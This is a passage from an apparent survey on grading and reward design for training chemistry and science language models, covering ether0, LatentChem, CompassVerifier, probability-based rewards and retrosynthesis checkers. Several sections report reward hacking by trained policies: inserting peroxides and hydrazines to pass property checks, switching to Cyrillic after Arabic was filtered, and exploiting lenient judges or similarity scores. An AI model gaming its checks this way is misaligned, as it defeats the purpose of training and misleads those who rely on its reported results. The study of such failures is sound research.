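Most of the improvement came with S. On CLEF, accuracy on these molecules rose by almost ten points while average similarity did not change, so similarity was nearly useless for detecting the progress the researchers wanted. Adding T to S gained another 0.6 and 2.2 points, which is some support for a mixed reward. That support may not extend to chemical prediction, because this model copies structures from pictures. A near miss in copying is often a single misread bond, while one in prediction can mean that the model has chosen the wrong reaction.

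*LatentChem* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict option. When the task is to generate a structure, an answer earns 2 points for an exact match of canonical SMILES, 1 point for the requested format and 0.5 for being a valid string. A wrong molecule can still earn the last 1.5 points, but they cancel out in the advantages when every answer in a group earns them.

Their evaluation also shows what a similarity reward might have encouraged. They reproduce published results for predicting the main product of a reaction, with both exact accuracy and average fingerprint similarity. OpenAI's o1-mini was exactly right in 26% of cases and had an average similarity of 0.31. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode was right in only 3% of cases but had a higher average similarity, 0.54. This is likely because invalid strings lower o1-mini's average, and because most reactions change only a few bonds,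 so a model could score well by returning the largest starting molecule almost unchanged. A policy trained on similarity alone could learn to do that.

### How ether0 grades its answers

The largest test of these checkers in training is ether0, the 24-billion-parameter chemistry model that Narayanan and colleagues built at the research organisation FutureHouse. Its training set has 640,730 problems in 375 tasks, which they drew from measurements on molecules that chemists have actually made. The count of tasks gives a misleading picture of the training. Of the 375 tasks, 364 are multiple-choice tasks about properties such as scent, toxicity or binding to a receptor, and together they supply only about 16,000 problems. The rest ask for a molecule or a reaction. (The published counts for the separate tasks add up to slightly less than the stated total.)

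| Kind of problem | Problems | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| One right molecule, from a systematic name, a description or a reaction | about 190,000 | The same structure as the reference |
| A natural compound, from its formula and facts about the organism | about 74,000 | A Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference |
| Any molecule that meets stated conditions, such as a formula, a functional group or a change in solubility | about 284,000 | The conditions and a test of plausibility |
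| A one-step synthesis of a target | about 67,000 | Purchasable ingredients that, by a trained model's prediction, give the target |
| Multiple choice | about 16,000 | The right option |

The reward is a product,

reward = format × accuracy,

where each factor is 0 or 1. A right molecule outside the required answer markers earns nothing, and neither does a well-formatted wrong one. The researchers made one exception, in an early stage of training on formulas, functional groups and natural compounds. There, an answer with the right formula that failed another condition earned 0.5.

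For problems with one right molecule, the checker compares canonical SMILES that include stereochemistry. It therefore correctly rejects D-alanine when the reference answer is L-alanine, but it also rejects 2-pyridone when the reference is its tautomer, 2-hydroxypyridine. The researchers kept molecules with counterions in the data, so a free acid would be rejected if the reference were its salt, even if the question didn't specify which form to give.

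The 0.7 threshold for natural compounds exists because a formula and a few facts about an organism seldom determine a single structure. It is stricter than it sounds, since two molecules with equal numbers of fragments must share about 82% of them to reach it. Yet with the usual ECFP4 fingerprint, elaidic acid would get full credit when the organism makes oleic acid, and the molecular formula doesn't distinguish them either. Full credit is therefore better read as a sign that the answer is closely related to the correct structure than as proof that it is identical.

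The researchers first trained a model to imitate 14,021 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which another model had shortened. They kept examples with wrong answers because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. Next, they trained seven specialist models with GRPO, trained one model to imitate 186,010 of the specialists' responses, and then trained that model with GRPO on all tasks. To reduce the number of groups with equal rewards, they stored problems that had recently produced both right and wrong answers and drew part of each batch from this store. In reaction prediction, the share of groups with unequal rewards stayed above 40% with the store but fell to nearly 20% without it.

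On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions from patents, scored 64.1% on the same test. When the researchers retrained the Molecular Transformer on their own set of about 60,000 reactions, it stayed below 30%, a level ether0 passed with a tenth of the data.

These results are strong for a measure that counts a product with one wrong bond as wrong. They don't show that reinforcement learning needs so little chemistry data in total, because ether0 started from a large language model that had presumably already been trained on a good deal of chemistry, whereas the retrained Molecular Transformer was trained from scratch. The original Molecular Transformer was also tested on reactions from a different source than its training data, while ether0 was trained and tested on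 the same collection.

Ether0 also had the highest accuracy on every kind of open-answer problem, ahead of the general models from early 2025 and four chemists who could use a drawing program but couldn't look anything up. On multiple choice, it scored 50.1%, below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%.

ether0 performs unevenly outside its own problem formats. In results that Ye and colleagues reproduce from another benchmark, it succeeded in 94% of requests to add a functional group but in none of the requests to improve a molecule's properties, including solubility, for which it had trained on almost 116,000 problems. Narayanan and colleagues say that the intensive training removed the model's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so it may have failed because of the unfamiliar wording rather than the chemistry.

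### Molecules that satisfy the conditions on paper

The problems that state conditions for the molecule to meet are the easiest to exploit, because the checker has no reference structure to compare with. Any molecule with the right formula passes, even if it is unstable or impossible to make. Narayanan and colleagues first tried hand-written rules, trained models and QED, a formula that scores how closely a molecule resembles known drugs, but the policy learned to get around them. To add oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, in which two oxygens are joined by a weak bond. To raise solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain two neighbouring nitrogens and are often toxic.

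Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless use QED itself as a training reward and describe such rewards as objective and reproducible, which is true in the sense that anyone can recompute the score. But the experience with ether0 suggests that a reproducible score is no harder to exploit than any other if it measures the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues also concede that maximising QED alone may be of limited use.

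The replacement tested whether a proposed molecule was plausible by comparing it with molecules that already exist. The researchers collected compounds with evidence that someone had synthesised them, such as at least one reported laboratory assay. They stored every ring system in these compounds and every local fragment, meaning an atom with its surroundings up to two bonds away. The program cuts up a proposed molecule in the same way and looks up each piece, and the answer fails if any piece is missing. The pieces are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally gives a match for one that was never stored.

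Narayanan and colleagues call the test essential but admit that it is conservative. It rejects any molecule with a new ring system, however stable, even though medicinal chemists sometimes want one. It would have rejected many important compounds before they were first synthesized. During training on formulas and on completing partial SMILES strings, it rejected many answers, but the researchers don't say how many of these were reasonable molecules. The final evaluation also used the test, so ether0 was compared with models that had not trained on it.

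It can also accept molecules that it should reject, because it examines fragments rather than the whole molecule. For example, a molecule with an amine at one end of a long chain and an acid chloride at the other consists of familiar fragments, but its two ends would react with each other.

The policy soon began producing answers that were plausible but undesirable. Nitro groups became too frequent; they are common in chemistry, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. The researchers listed the features they didn't want: nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines, charged amines, multiple thiol bonds, and saturated chains of seven or more carbons. Peroxides and hydrazines probably had to be listed because some real compounds contain them (the malaria drug artemisinin is a peroxide), so they can pass the plausibility test.

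They used the list twice. First, when they collected the specialists' responses for imitation, they discarded answers with any of these features on four kinds of task. They did not filter SMILES completion, because too few answers would have survived. Second, in the last 50 of the 434 steps of final training, they gave a bonus of 1 to correct answers without these features on problems with stated conditions.

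Narayanan and colleagues wanted to discourage these features without marking correct answers as wrong. GRPO makes that difficult because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so an answer that misses the bonus is penalized whenever the others receive it. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and one contains a nitro group. The rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the answer with the nitro group gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as the only wrong answer in a group of four would get under the plain reward.

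A list suited to drug design also causes problems with natural compounds, one of the four kinds of task to which the researchers applied the filter. If a specialist had correctly identified oleic acid, the filter would have discarded the answer before the next stage, because the molecule's two saturated stretches of seven or more carbons make it too unlike a drug.

### What the written reasoning contributes

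All these checkers grade only the final string, not the chemical reasoning before it, even though that reasoning seems to help. Narayanan and colleagues trained a version of ether0 to answer without reasoning, and it did worse on most tasks, although reasoning brought no clear benefit in solubility editing or SMILES completion. Reasoning can also help a model reach the right structure even when the chemistry in it is poor.

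In ether0, the text got worse as accuracy rose. Made-up chemicals, nonsense formatting and characters from other alphabets appeared during the specialist training, especially in naming, solubility editing and synthesis planning. The researchers used a judge model to remove bad reasoning before the imitation stage. After the judge filtered out Arabic characters, the policy began using Cyrillic ones, so the researchers added a rule that searched for foreign alphabets. Removing the bad reasoning raised test accuracy by a few percentage points.

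The researchers instructed the judge model to check only typos, formatting and relevance to the problem, and not to analyse the accuracy of scientific claims. Later, five experts each rated 15 samples of reasoning on whether the reasoning was genuine, whether the answer followed from it and whether it explored alternatives. They were not asked to rate chemical correctness. The researchers report that the experts found the reasoning generally coherent, but coherent reasoning can still contain false statements about chemistry.

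Wen and colleagues likewise say that they did not measure the quality of the reasoning directly. Their reward increases when the reasoning exceeds a minimum length and decreases when it is too long or contains words such as "example", which suggest copying from the prompt. A policy could meet all of these conditions with irrelevant chemistry.

LatentChem can compute for several steps on internal vectors before it writes anything. It learned from written reasoning in earlier training stages, but after GRPO with rewards only for format, validity and correctness, it typically wrote only a full stop or a colon before the answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that internal vectors suit chemistry better than language does. Another explanation is that the model dropped its written reasoning because the reward didn't depend on it and the researchers had switched off the usual penalty for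 drifting away from the earlier model.

With its internal steps disabled, the model wrote out its reasoning again. Asked to make a molecule with an ethylamino group and a sulfone more soluble, it misidentified the first group as a methylpiperazine and the second as a sulfonamide, then proposed replacing the ethyl group with a larger and probably more water-repelling one. With its internal steps restored, it removed the ethyl group, a sensible change that happens to give the antibiotic dapsone. A program that estimates solubility can distinguish the two answers, but it would give a good answer the same reward whether or not false chemistry preceded it.

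## Grading a written answer against a reference

A program can compare two numbers or two molecules by converting both to a standard form, but sentences have no such form. With a list of synonyms, a program might match "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction", but it could not determine whether two explanations of a heart attack agree. Designers therefore use a judge model to compare a written answer with the reference.

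*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the procedure as

v = LLM(q, r, c),

where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. The verdict is usually "correct" or "incorrect", which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Some designers ask for a graded score instead, as Gunjal and colleagues do in a baseline they call Reference-Likert.

A judge model can also score an answer without a reference. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this subjective judgment, and they call comparison with a stored answer objective judgment. The main practical difference is how much knowledge the judge needs. For example, a response to the earlier question about the enzyme that unwinds DNA might be a fluent paragraph about topoisomerase, which relieves the twisting that unwinding causes. Without a reference, detecting the mistake requires knowledge of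 the right answer. With "helicase" as the reference, it only requires recognizing that the response names a different enzyme. Comparison with a reference is still not fully objective, because two judges with the same reference can disagree about what counts as a match.

### Strict and lenient judges

Chen and colleagues give strict instructions to their judge model for science questions, described earlier. It must identify the key points in the reference, check that the answer contains all of them and verify the answer's factual accuracy. When in doubt, it must answer "No".

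*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of textbook and olympiad physics problems, uses more lenient grading instructions for short phrases. Its judge accepts synonyms and accepts a right answer inside a longer explanation if the answer is unambiguous. It rejects a related but different concept, such as "radiation pressure" when the reference is "tidal forces".

The table applies both sets of rules to the question "What is the first-line treatment for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction?" The reference answer is "intramuscular adrenaline". The verdicts come from reading the rules literally, and a real judge model might give different ones.

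| Response | Difference from the reference | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injection of epinephrine into the thigh muscle | Paraphrase | Match | Match |
| Intramuscular adrenaline, repeated after five minutes if there is no improvement | Adds a true detail | Match | Match |
| Intramuscular adrenaline, 5 mg for an adult | Adds a false detail (the usual dose is 0.5 mg) | No match | Match |
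| Adrenaline | Omits the route | No match | Match |
| Intramuscular noradrenaline | Names a related but different drug | No match | No match |

Comparison with the reference isn't enough to grade the two responses that add a detail. The reference doesn't mention repeat doses or amounts, so the strict judge can only check these details from its own medical knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't include the usual dose, the judge may pass the overdose. If it leaves doubt about the second injection, the judge has to reject a good answer under the rule about doubt.

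If these five responses formed one GRPO group, the strict judge would give each of the first two an advantage of about +1.22 and each of the others −0.82. The lenient judge would give each of the first four +0.5 and the noradrenaline response −2. Under either judge, the response that leaves out the route gets the same yes-or-no verdict, and therefore the same advantage, as the one that recommends ten times the usual dose.

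### How CompassVerifier learned to grade

CompassVerifier is a family of judge models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained only to compare answers with references. Liu and colleagues began with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 language models. Three smaller models graded each response, and the researchers discarded the easy cases on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest several times using differently worded instructions. Responses with consistent verdicts went into the training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the disputed ones, and 2,817 of these became the VerifierBench test set.

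The training data has 96,832 examples from three sources:

- 54,420 come from the consistent DeepSeek-V3 verdicts.
- 24,294 are synthetic cases built around mistakes that judge models often make. For example, a judge should accept an answer that agrees after unit conversion, and reject a response that finds the right answer but then abandons it for a wrong one.
- 18,118 contain formulas rewritten in equivalent forms, which a computer-algebra program checked.

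More than half of the training labels therefore started as another judge model's outputs. Experts reviewed 5,000 samples to find typical errors, but a mistake that DeepSeek-V3 made under every wording could have remained in the labels.

VerifierBench covers seven types of answer: multiple choice, numbers, short text, formulas, sequences, answers with several parts, and yes or no. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended questions and numbers with an unclear tolerance. Their results therefore apply to phrases and provide little evidence about paragraphs of explanation.

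Under the standard grading instructions, the judge must treat the reference as always correct and the question as valid ("NEVER QUESTION THEM"). It must compare only the final answer with the reference and ignore errors in the reasoning. It should accept different wording with the same meaning, but every part of a multi-part answer has to match. It returns one letter, for correct, incorrect or invalid, where "invalid" covers responses that are cut off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer.

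Without the rule about the reference, a judge model might answer the question itself and grade the response against its own answer. But the rule also requires the judge to grade against the reference even when it detects that the reference is wrong. The human annotators had no such rule and could mark an item invalid because its question or reference was faulty.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on VerifierBench, counting "invalid" as "incorrect".

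| Judge model | Science | Knowledge | General reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.8 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 86.8 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 76.3 |
| xVerify-8B | 88.7 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.4 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 69.4 |

On short text, the type closest to this section's subject, CompassVerifier-32B was right 88.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 83.1%.

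Much of CompassVerifier's lead over general models comes from the test conditions, because every model had to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, reran VerifierBench and let the general models reason first. Qwen3-8B rose from an average of 59% in the original test to 86%. GPT-5 scored 91.8%, slightly ahead of CompassVerifier-32B at 89.9%. CompassVerifier still needs much less compute, since its verdict is a single token, which matters when training needs millions of verdicts.

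Liu and colleagues compare CompassVerifier with a rule-based checker only as a reward for training on mathematics. They trained a four-billion-parameter model that initially solved 2.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. It reached 8.9% with the rule-based Math-Verify as its reward and 21.2% with CompassVerifier-32B. With a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the judge, it reached 19.6%, so most of the gain over Math-Verify came from using a judge model at all. The researchers had removed every training problem with a whole-number answer, the kind that rules handle best, so Math-Verify would probably trail by less on an ordinary set of problems.

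### Error rates on science questions

Zheng and colleagues also built a harder test, SCI-VerifyBench, with 500 responses in each of five fields. They kept only responses on which five language models disagreed, and at least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher labelled each one. Right and wrong responses are balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The overall figure includes mathematics and general questions.

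| Judge model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.4 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 |

GPT-5 misgraded one in nine chemistry or biology responses and one in four physics responses. It would do better on ordinary responses, because the selection removed the easy cases. But the references average only 25 tokens, and the researchers dropped responses on which the human experts disagreed, so longer answers with debatable verdicts could well be harder to grade.

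CompassVerifier loses its advantage on this test, scoring slightly below the general model Llama-3.3-70B. SCI-Verifier, the judge model that Zheng and colleagues trained, leads overall, but its training data came from the same process as the test. They write that it beats the open models in every discipline, but in their own chemistry results it does not beat GPT-oss-120B, which scores 84.2%.

Judges had the most trouble recognizing answers that were equivalent to the reference but written in an unfamiliar form. When Zheng and colleagues tested judges on rewritten versions of right answers, even GPT-5 scored below 50% in mathematics and physics. The wording of the grading prompt also matters. On another benchmark, a general model with 30 billion parameters fell from 88.7% to 75.4% when the researchers changed it, while SCI-Verifier-8B fell by less than a percentage point.

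These accuracy figures don't separate false positives from false negatives. Liu and colleagues noticed that most of their disputed responses turned out to be wrong, which fits the tendency of judge models to accept wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of error on 500 mathematics responses. Their judge model accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 right ones. One response that the judge accepted had changed the signs in the sum and left the answer box empty. This judge was a poor one, wrong about half the time, so these numbers are better evidence of the direction of error than of its usual size. Gupta and Joshi list exceptions to this tendency, including AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

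### Making the questions easier to grade

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company dealt with these errors while training a large open-weight model. Reflection started with over a million mathematics and science questions that had reference answers. After filtering, the pool was 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology, and the rest was other sciences. The computer-algebra library SymPy checked the mathematics answers, and a judge model compared the science answers with their references.

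At first, the mathematics checker rejected right answers in unfamiliar notation, such as a plain-text "sqrt(13)", and accepted some wrong ones because it had converted the text to the wrong kind of mathematical object. Reflection corrected these faults and removed questions whose reference answers the checker couldn't read, since it would otherwise have fallen back on comparing text.

The judge model graded inconsistently. If the reference was 3.5 m/s, it sometimes accepted 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s and sometimes didn't. Answers could also differ because one response took gravitational acceleration as 9.8 m/s² and another as 9.81 m/s². The policy then earned or lost the reward by chance for equally good reasoning. Reflection rewrote the questions to specify the units, the precision and any constants. This addresses the cause, since there is no single right verdict when a question leaves the form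 of the answer open.

Reflection also removed questions on which the judge gave different verdicts to the same answer, and capped most answers at 200 characters so that the policy couldn't hedge by listing several possibilities. It dropped proofs, written explanations and questions with several answers because they were too hard to grade this way. People posting on science forums often want an explanation, and a model turned their posts into questions with short answers. For example, "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" became a question about what the moment of inertia is. The rewritten question is far easier to grade reliably, but the reward no longer depends on the derivation.

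To avoid reward hacking, Chen, Chen and colleagues train models with only a rule-based checker and use a judge model to score the finished models. This discards much of the training signal. Of 6,720 answers, the rules accepted 739, and the judge accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. The rules recognised only about 30% of the correct answers if the judge was always right, and a larger share if it accepted some wrong ones.

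### Using the policy's own probabilities

Another way to avoid a judge model is to measure how likely the policy is to write the reference answer after its own reasoning. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps everything the policy wrote before its boxed answer, replaces the boxed answer with the reference, and runs the text through the policy again. The reward is the sum of the log probabilities that the policy assigns to the reference's tokens. Reasoning that leads towards the reference makes it more probable, which raises the reward.

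*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced a related method, VeriFree, which rewards a piece of reasoning with the probability that the policy will then write the reference word for word. If that probability is 30%, an exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.3. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Because this keeps the same average but removes the randomness of sampling an answer, VeriFree's estimates vary no more than the checker's, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes.

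That equivalence holds only if there is one way to write the right answer. If the policy writes "adrenaline" 30% of the time and "epinephrine" 60% of the time, it is right in 90% of attempts, but its reward is only 0.3 if the reference is "adrenaline". A judge model easily recognizes both names as correct.

Long references cause a different problem. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a reference of three tokens has a probability of 0.51, but one of thirty tokens has a probability of about 0.001. *RLPR* (2025) removes this limit on length by averaging the token probabilities, which gives 0.8 in both cases. However, an average can hide a change in the word that matters. Suppose a reference has twenty tokens, of which nineteen are routine, with a probability of 0.95 each, and one names the drug. If the policy's probability for the drug falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the average only falls from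 0.95 to 0.90, while the probability of the whole reference falls from 0.34 to 0.004. Differences in how well the policy predicts the routine words could easily outweigh the change in the drug's probability.

Logarithms also avoid vanishingly small numbers, and they change what the policy learns. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probability-based reward is nearly the same whether the right answer has a probability of 0.01 or 0, while a logarithmic reward differs enormously between the two. Models trained on the logarithm therefore keep some probability on every plausible answer and are less often confidently wrong. In the paper's experiments, probability and logarithmic rewards led to success rates similar to those from ordinary checking, and were ahead of it at the standard group size of 32.

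*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) tries to give credit for paraphrases of the reference. The reward is the probability that the policy would produce the reference, given its own answer. If the policy has learned that "epinephrine" and "adrenaline" are the same drug, it should assign a high probability to one name given the other. This comes close to using the policy as its own judge, so the reward depends on how much the policy has already learned about the subject.

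All these methods remove the judge model that a policy could learn to exploit. They don't directly reward sound reasoning, because reasoning that guesses the reference in its first line can make the reference as probable as a careful argument does.

### Errors in the reference

As with a faulty rubric, even a perfect judge model would repeat every error in the references. If 5% of the references were wrong, a policy that answered every question correctly would earn an average reward of 0.95, and it could earn more only by learning the wrong answers. Rewards based on probability would also favour reasoning that leads to the wrong reference.

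A wrong reference does more harm when it is plausible. If it contains a random typing error, the policy will probably never match it, so every answer in the group gets zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. If it repeats a common misconception, some answers will match it, and training will favour them over the right ones every time the question comes up.

Few developers publish the share of wrong references in their training data, and Reflection gives no figure for the ones it removed. Published test sets give some idea of how common they are. The audit by Ran and colleagues, described earlier, found faulty references in more than a quarter of the question templates. In VerifierBench, 199 of the 2,817 items are labeled "invalid", but this label covers broken responses as well as faulty questions and references.

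An incomplete reference is harder to detect than a wrong one. The anaphylaxis reference is correct but gives no dose, so a response earns nothing extra for stating the right dose. Similarly, Reflection's references for forum questions are limited to what the replies contain, because a model extracts them from those replies.

Reflection used several methods to find wrong references. It had a model review each reference, had a model work out the answer again with tools, and had several models solve the question independently, keeping the question only if they agreed. It also dropped questions on which a weak model did better than a strong one, since the weak model may share a misconception with the reference that the strong one avoids.

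But all these filters rely on the judgement of language models. A wrong reference will probably pass if strong and weak models make the same mistake. The filters may also reject a correct reference when the models agree on a wrong answer, which removes a question the policy could have learned a lot from.

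## When a single reference marks valid alternatives wrong

Even a correct reference causes grading errors if the question has other correct answers. Many such questions come from retrosynthesis, the task of proposing ingredients that react to give a target molecule. For example, paracetamol forms when 4-aminophenol reacts with acetic anhydride. Acetyl chloride or hot acetic acid can replace the anhydride, and one industrial process instead rearranges the oxime of 4-hydroxyacetophenone. A dataset built from patents usually records only one or a few of these reactions. A checker can ignore the order of the ingredients and the spelling of their SMILES strings, but it still rejects any set of ingredients that differs from the record.

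### One group of eight answers

Suppose the dataset records the reaction with acetic anhydride, and the policy writes eight answers. Two match the record, three are valid alternatives and three are wrong. The table shows the GRPO advantages under two rewards.

| Proposed ingredients | Number of answers | Advantage if only the record counts | Advantage if every valid answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
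| 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride | 2 | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| 4-aminophenol and acetyl chloride; 4-aminophenol and acetic acid; the oxime | 3 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Aniline and acetic anhydride; 4-aminophenol and formic acid; phenol and acetamide | 3 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

If only the recorded answer counts as correct, the valid alternatives get the same advantage as the wrong answers, so the update discourages a working industrial process as strongly as a mixture that cannot produce paracetamol. If every valid answer counts, the mean reward is 0.625, the standard deviation is about 0.48, and only the wrong answers become less likely.

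The problem persists as the policy improves. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, the policy writes the recorded answer once and valid alternatives seven times. The recorded answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each alternative gets −0.38. Since all eight answers are valid, the policy can only learn which reaction the patent used. If all eight are valid but none matches the recorded answer, the group has no effect. Over many updates, the policy may lose alternatives that a chemist would want when an ingredient is expensive, toxic or out of stock.

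### Why some researchers keep exact matching

A looser rule can credit routes that would never work. Most syntheses take several reactions, so planning programs work backwards from the target molecule until every branch ends in a compound that a supplier sells. Many evaluations count the target as solved at that point, without testing whether the reactions are possible.

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning*, defend exact matching on the grounds that a looser measure, the success rate for whole routes, accumulates false positives. They point to models whose five best guesses for a single reaction include the recorded one 60 to 80% of the time. When a search program combines these guesses into whole routes, the reported success rate is 85 to 94%, even though a whole route should be harder to get right than one step. Valid routes missing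 from the records would also raise the success rate, so these figures alone don't show how many of the credited routes are unworkable.

Morgunov and Batista (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* by inspecting the routes themselves. With a long search, the program Retro* reached purchasable ingredients for 73.2% of 190 targets but reproduced the recorded route for only 10.0%. One of its "solved" routes used tartaric acid as the source of a propargyl group, a three-carbon fragment with a triple bond. In another, a chlorophenyl group appeared in the product although no ingredient contained it. A policy rewarded for reaching purchasable ingredients would have little reason to avoid such steps.

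Exact matching would have rejected many of these routes, and it also depends on the quality of the record. Another solved route combined seven ingredients in one implausible step, and the reference route contained the same step. Exact matching would credit that step and reject a route that avoided it.

Zuo and colleagues' own measure also has the weakness they criticise in the looser one. It requires the starting materials to match a recorded set and the route to be no longer than the recorded one, but it doesn't compare the reactions in between, so a route with the right starting materials and impossible reactions would pass. This probably happens less often than with the looser measure, because a policy is unlikely to find exactly the right starting materials without a sensible route.

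### Several accepted references

A compromise is to keep exact matching but accept more than one reference. In the training reward of Zuo and colleagues, the policy's starting materials can match any of the sets recorded for the target. A response in the right format earns 0.5. A full match adds 1.5, minus small penalties for unreadable molecules and for a route longer than the reference. Any other response adds

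0.5 × (materials in both sets) / (materials in at least one set),

using whichever recorded set gives the highest value.

Suppose the only recorded set is A, B and C. A response that proposes A, B and D shares two of four materials and earns 0.75 in total, even if D makes the synthesis impossible. A valid route from E and F shares nothing and earns 0.5, the same as a meaningless route in the right format. Partial credit therefore ranks an unworkable route that resembles the recorded one above a valid alternative. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 33.9% to 36.6% when the model had one attempt per target. That accuracy also depends on matching recorded starting materials, so it can't show whether the model gained or lost valid alternatives.

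Morgunov and Batista generate additional references from the recorded route. While inspecting rejected answers, they noticed that some were shorter versions of the reference that started from a purchasable intermediate. Their program therefore finds every purchasable intermediate in the recorded route and also accepts routes that start from those intermediates. Suppose a chemist makes X from A and B, makes Y from C and D, and then makes the target from X and Y. If suppliers sell both X and Y, the program accepts four routes: the chemist can make both, buy only X, buy only Y, or buy both.

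They used this rule to test planning programs on 160 branched routes. Retro* reached purchasable ingredients every time with a long search, but only 33.8% of its routes matched an accepted reference. DirectMultiStep, which writes a whole route at once, had a match among its ten best routes for 57.5% of the targets, compared with 41.3% for AiZynthFinder, a search program. Morgunov discloses that he is the main developer of DirectMultiStep. Between two-step and five-step routes, AiZynthFinder's match rate fell from 75% to 15%, while DirectMultiStep's fell from 75% to 52.5%.

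AiZynthFinder may be worse at long syntheses, or it may find more valid routes that nobody recorded. Morgunov and Batista acknowledge that their rule can't distinguish these explanations, because it accepts only routes that are part of the one recorded synthesis. If the recorded synthesis of paracetamol uses 4-aminophenol, for example, the rule would never accept a route through the oxime.

The same route could also pass with one catalogue of purchasable compounds and fail with another. Only 56% of the 13,306 starting compounds in one large set of patent routes appear in the researchers' catalogue of about 313,000 compounds. The catalogues that other planning programs use differ in size by more than a factor of a thousand.

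### Predicting the reaction forwards

A checker doesn't need a recorded route if it can predict what the proposed ingredients would produce. A forward model is trained to predict the main product of a reaction, which is generally less ambiguous than choosing ingredients for a target. In the paracetamol example, a perfect forward model would return paracetamol for the five valid answers and something else for the other three, which would give the advantages in the table's last column.

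Narayanan and colleagues used such a reward for the retrosynthesis problems of ether0, their chemistry model. An answer passes if the forward model, the Molecular Transformer, predicts that it yields the target and if all the ingredients appear in manufacturers' catalogues. The reward does not depend on the recorded route.

The purchasability test also blocks a trick that would work for almost any target with an alcohol. Chemists often protect an alcohol by attaching a silicon group, which they remove later. A policy could therefore propose the protected version of the target and a reagent that removes the protection. The forward model would correctly predict the target, but the chemist would be no closer to making it. Suppliers seldom sell the protected form of a complicated target, so the answer fails the test. However, the test also rejects a good reaction if one ingredient isn't sold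 but can be made in a single easy step.

The larger risk is that the forward model is wrong. ether0 overtook the Molecular Transformer on the reaction-prediction test described earlier, so by that measure the policy learned to predict reactions better than the model that graded its retrosynthesis. The policy can also learn to favour reactions that the forward model wrongly accepts.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, combine a forward model with the recorded answer. They first trained a small model to imitate recorded reactions from USPTO-50K, a collection of about 50,000 reactions from US patents. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the Molecular Transformer as the forward model. In their main setting, an answer earns:

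- 1 if it matches the record and the forward model predicts the target
- 0.8 if it only matches the record
- 0.2 if only the forward model supports it
- −1 if neither holds, or if the program can't read the molecules

They use a different training algorithm, but GRPO's formula shows how these rewards would affect the paracetamol group. If the forward model made no mistakes, the recorded answers would get an advantage of about +1.32, the valid alternatives +0.31 and the wrong answers −1.19. Training would still favor the recorded answers, but it would also make the valid alternatives more likely.

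The table compares the imitation-trained model with models trained using three versions of the reward. Exact match is the share of first answers that match the record. Round-trip accuracy is the share from which the forward model recovers the target.

| Training | Reward if only the record matches | Reward if only the forward model agrees | Exact match | Round-trip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
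| Imitation only | – | – | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| Main setting | 0.8 | 0.2 | 57.9% | 90.1% |
| Second setting | 1 | 0 | 48.7% | 93.8% |
| Third setting | 1 | 1 | 52.4% | 88.3% |

(An answer that passes both tests earns 2 in the third setting and 1 in the others.)

Even before reinforcement learning, at least a quarter of the model's first answers passed the forward model without matching the record. In the main setting, training raised that share to almost a third without reducing exact matches. The other two settings are puzzling. In the second, passing the forward model adds nothing to the reward for an answer that matches the record and only raises the reward for other answers from −1 to 0, yet this setting produced the highest round-trip accuracy and the fewest exact matches. Lan and colleagues don't claim to explain this. Each setting has only one result, so some of the difference may come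 from chance variation between training runs.

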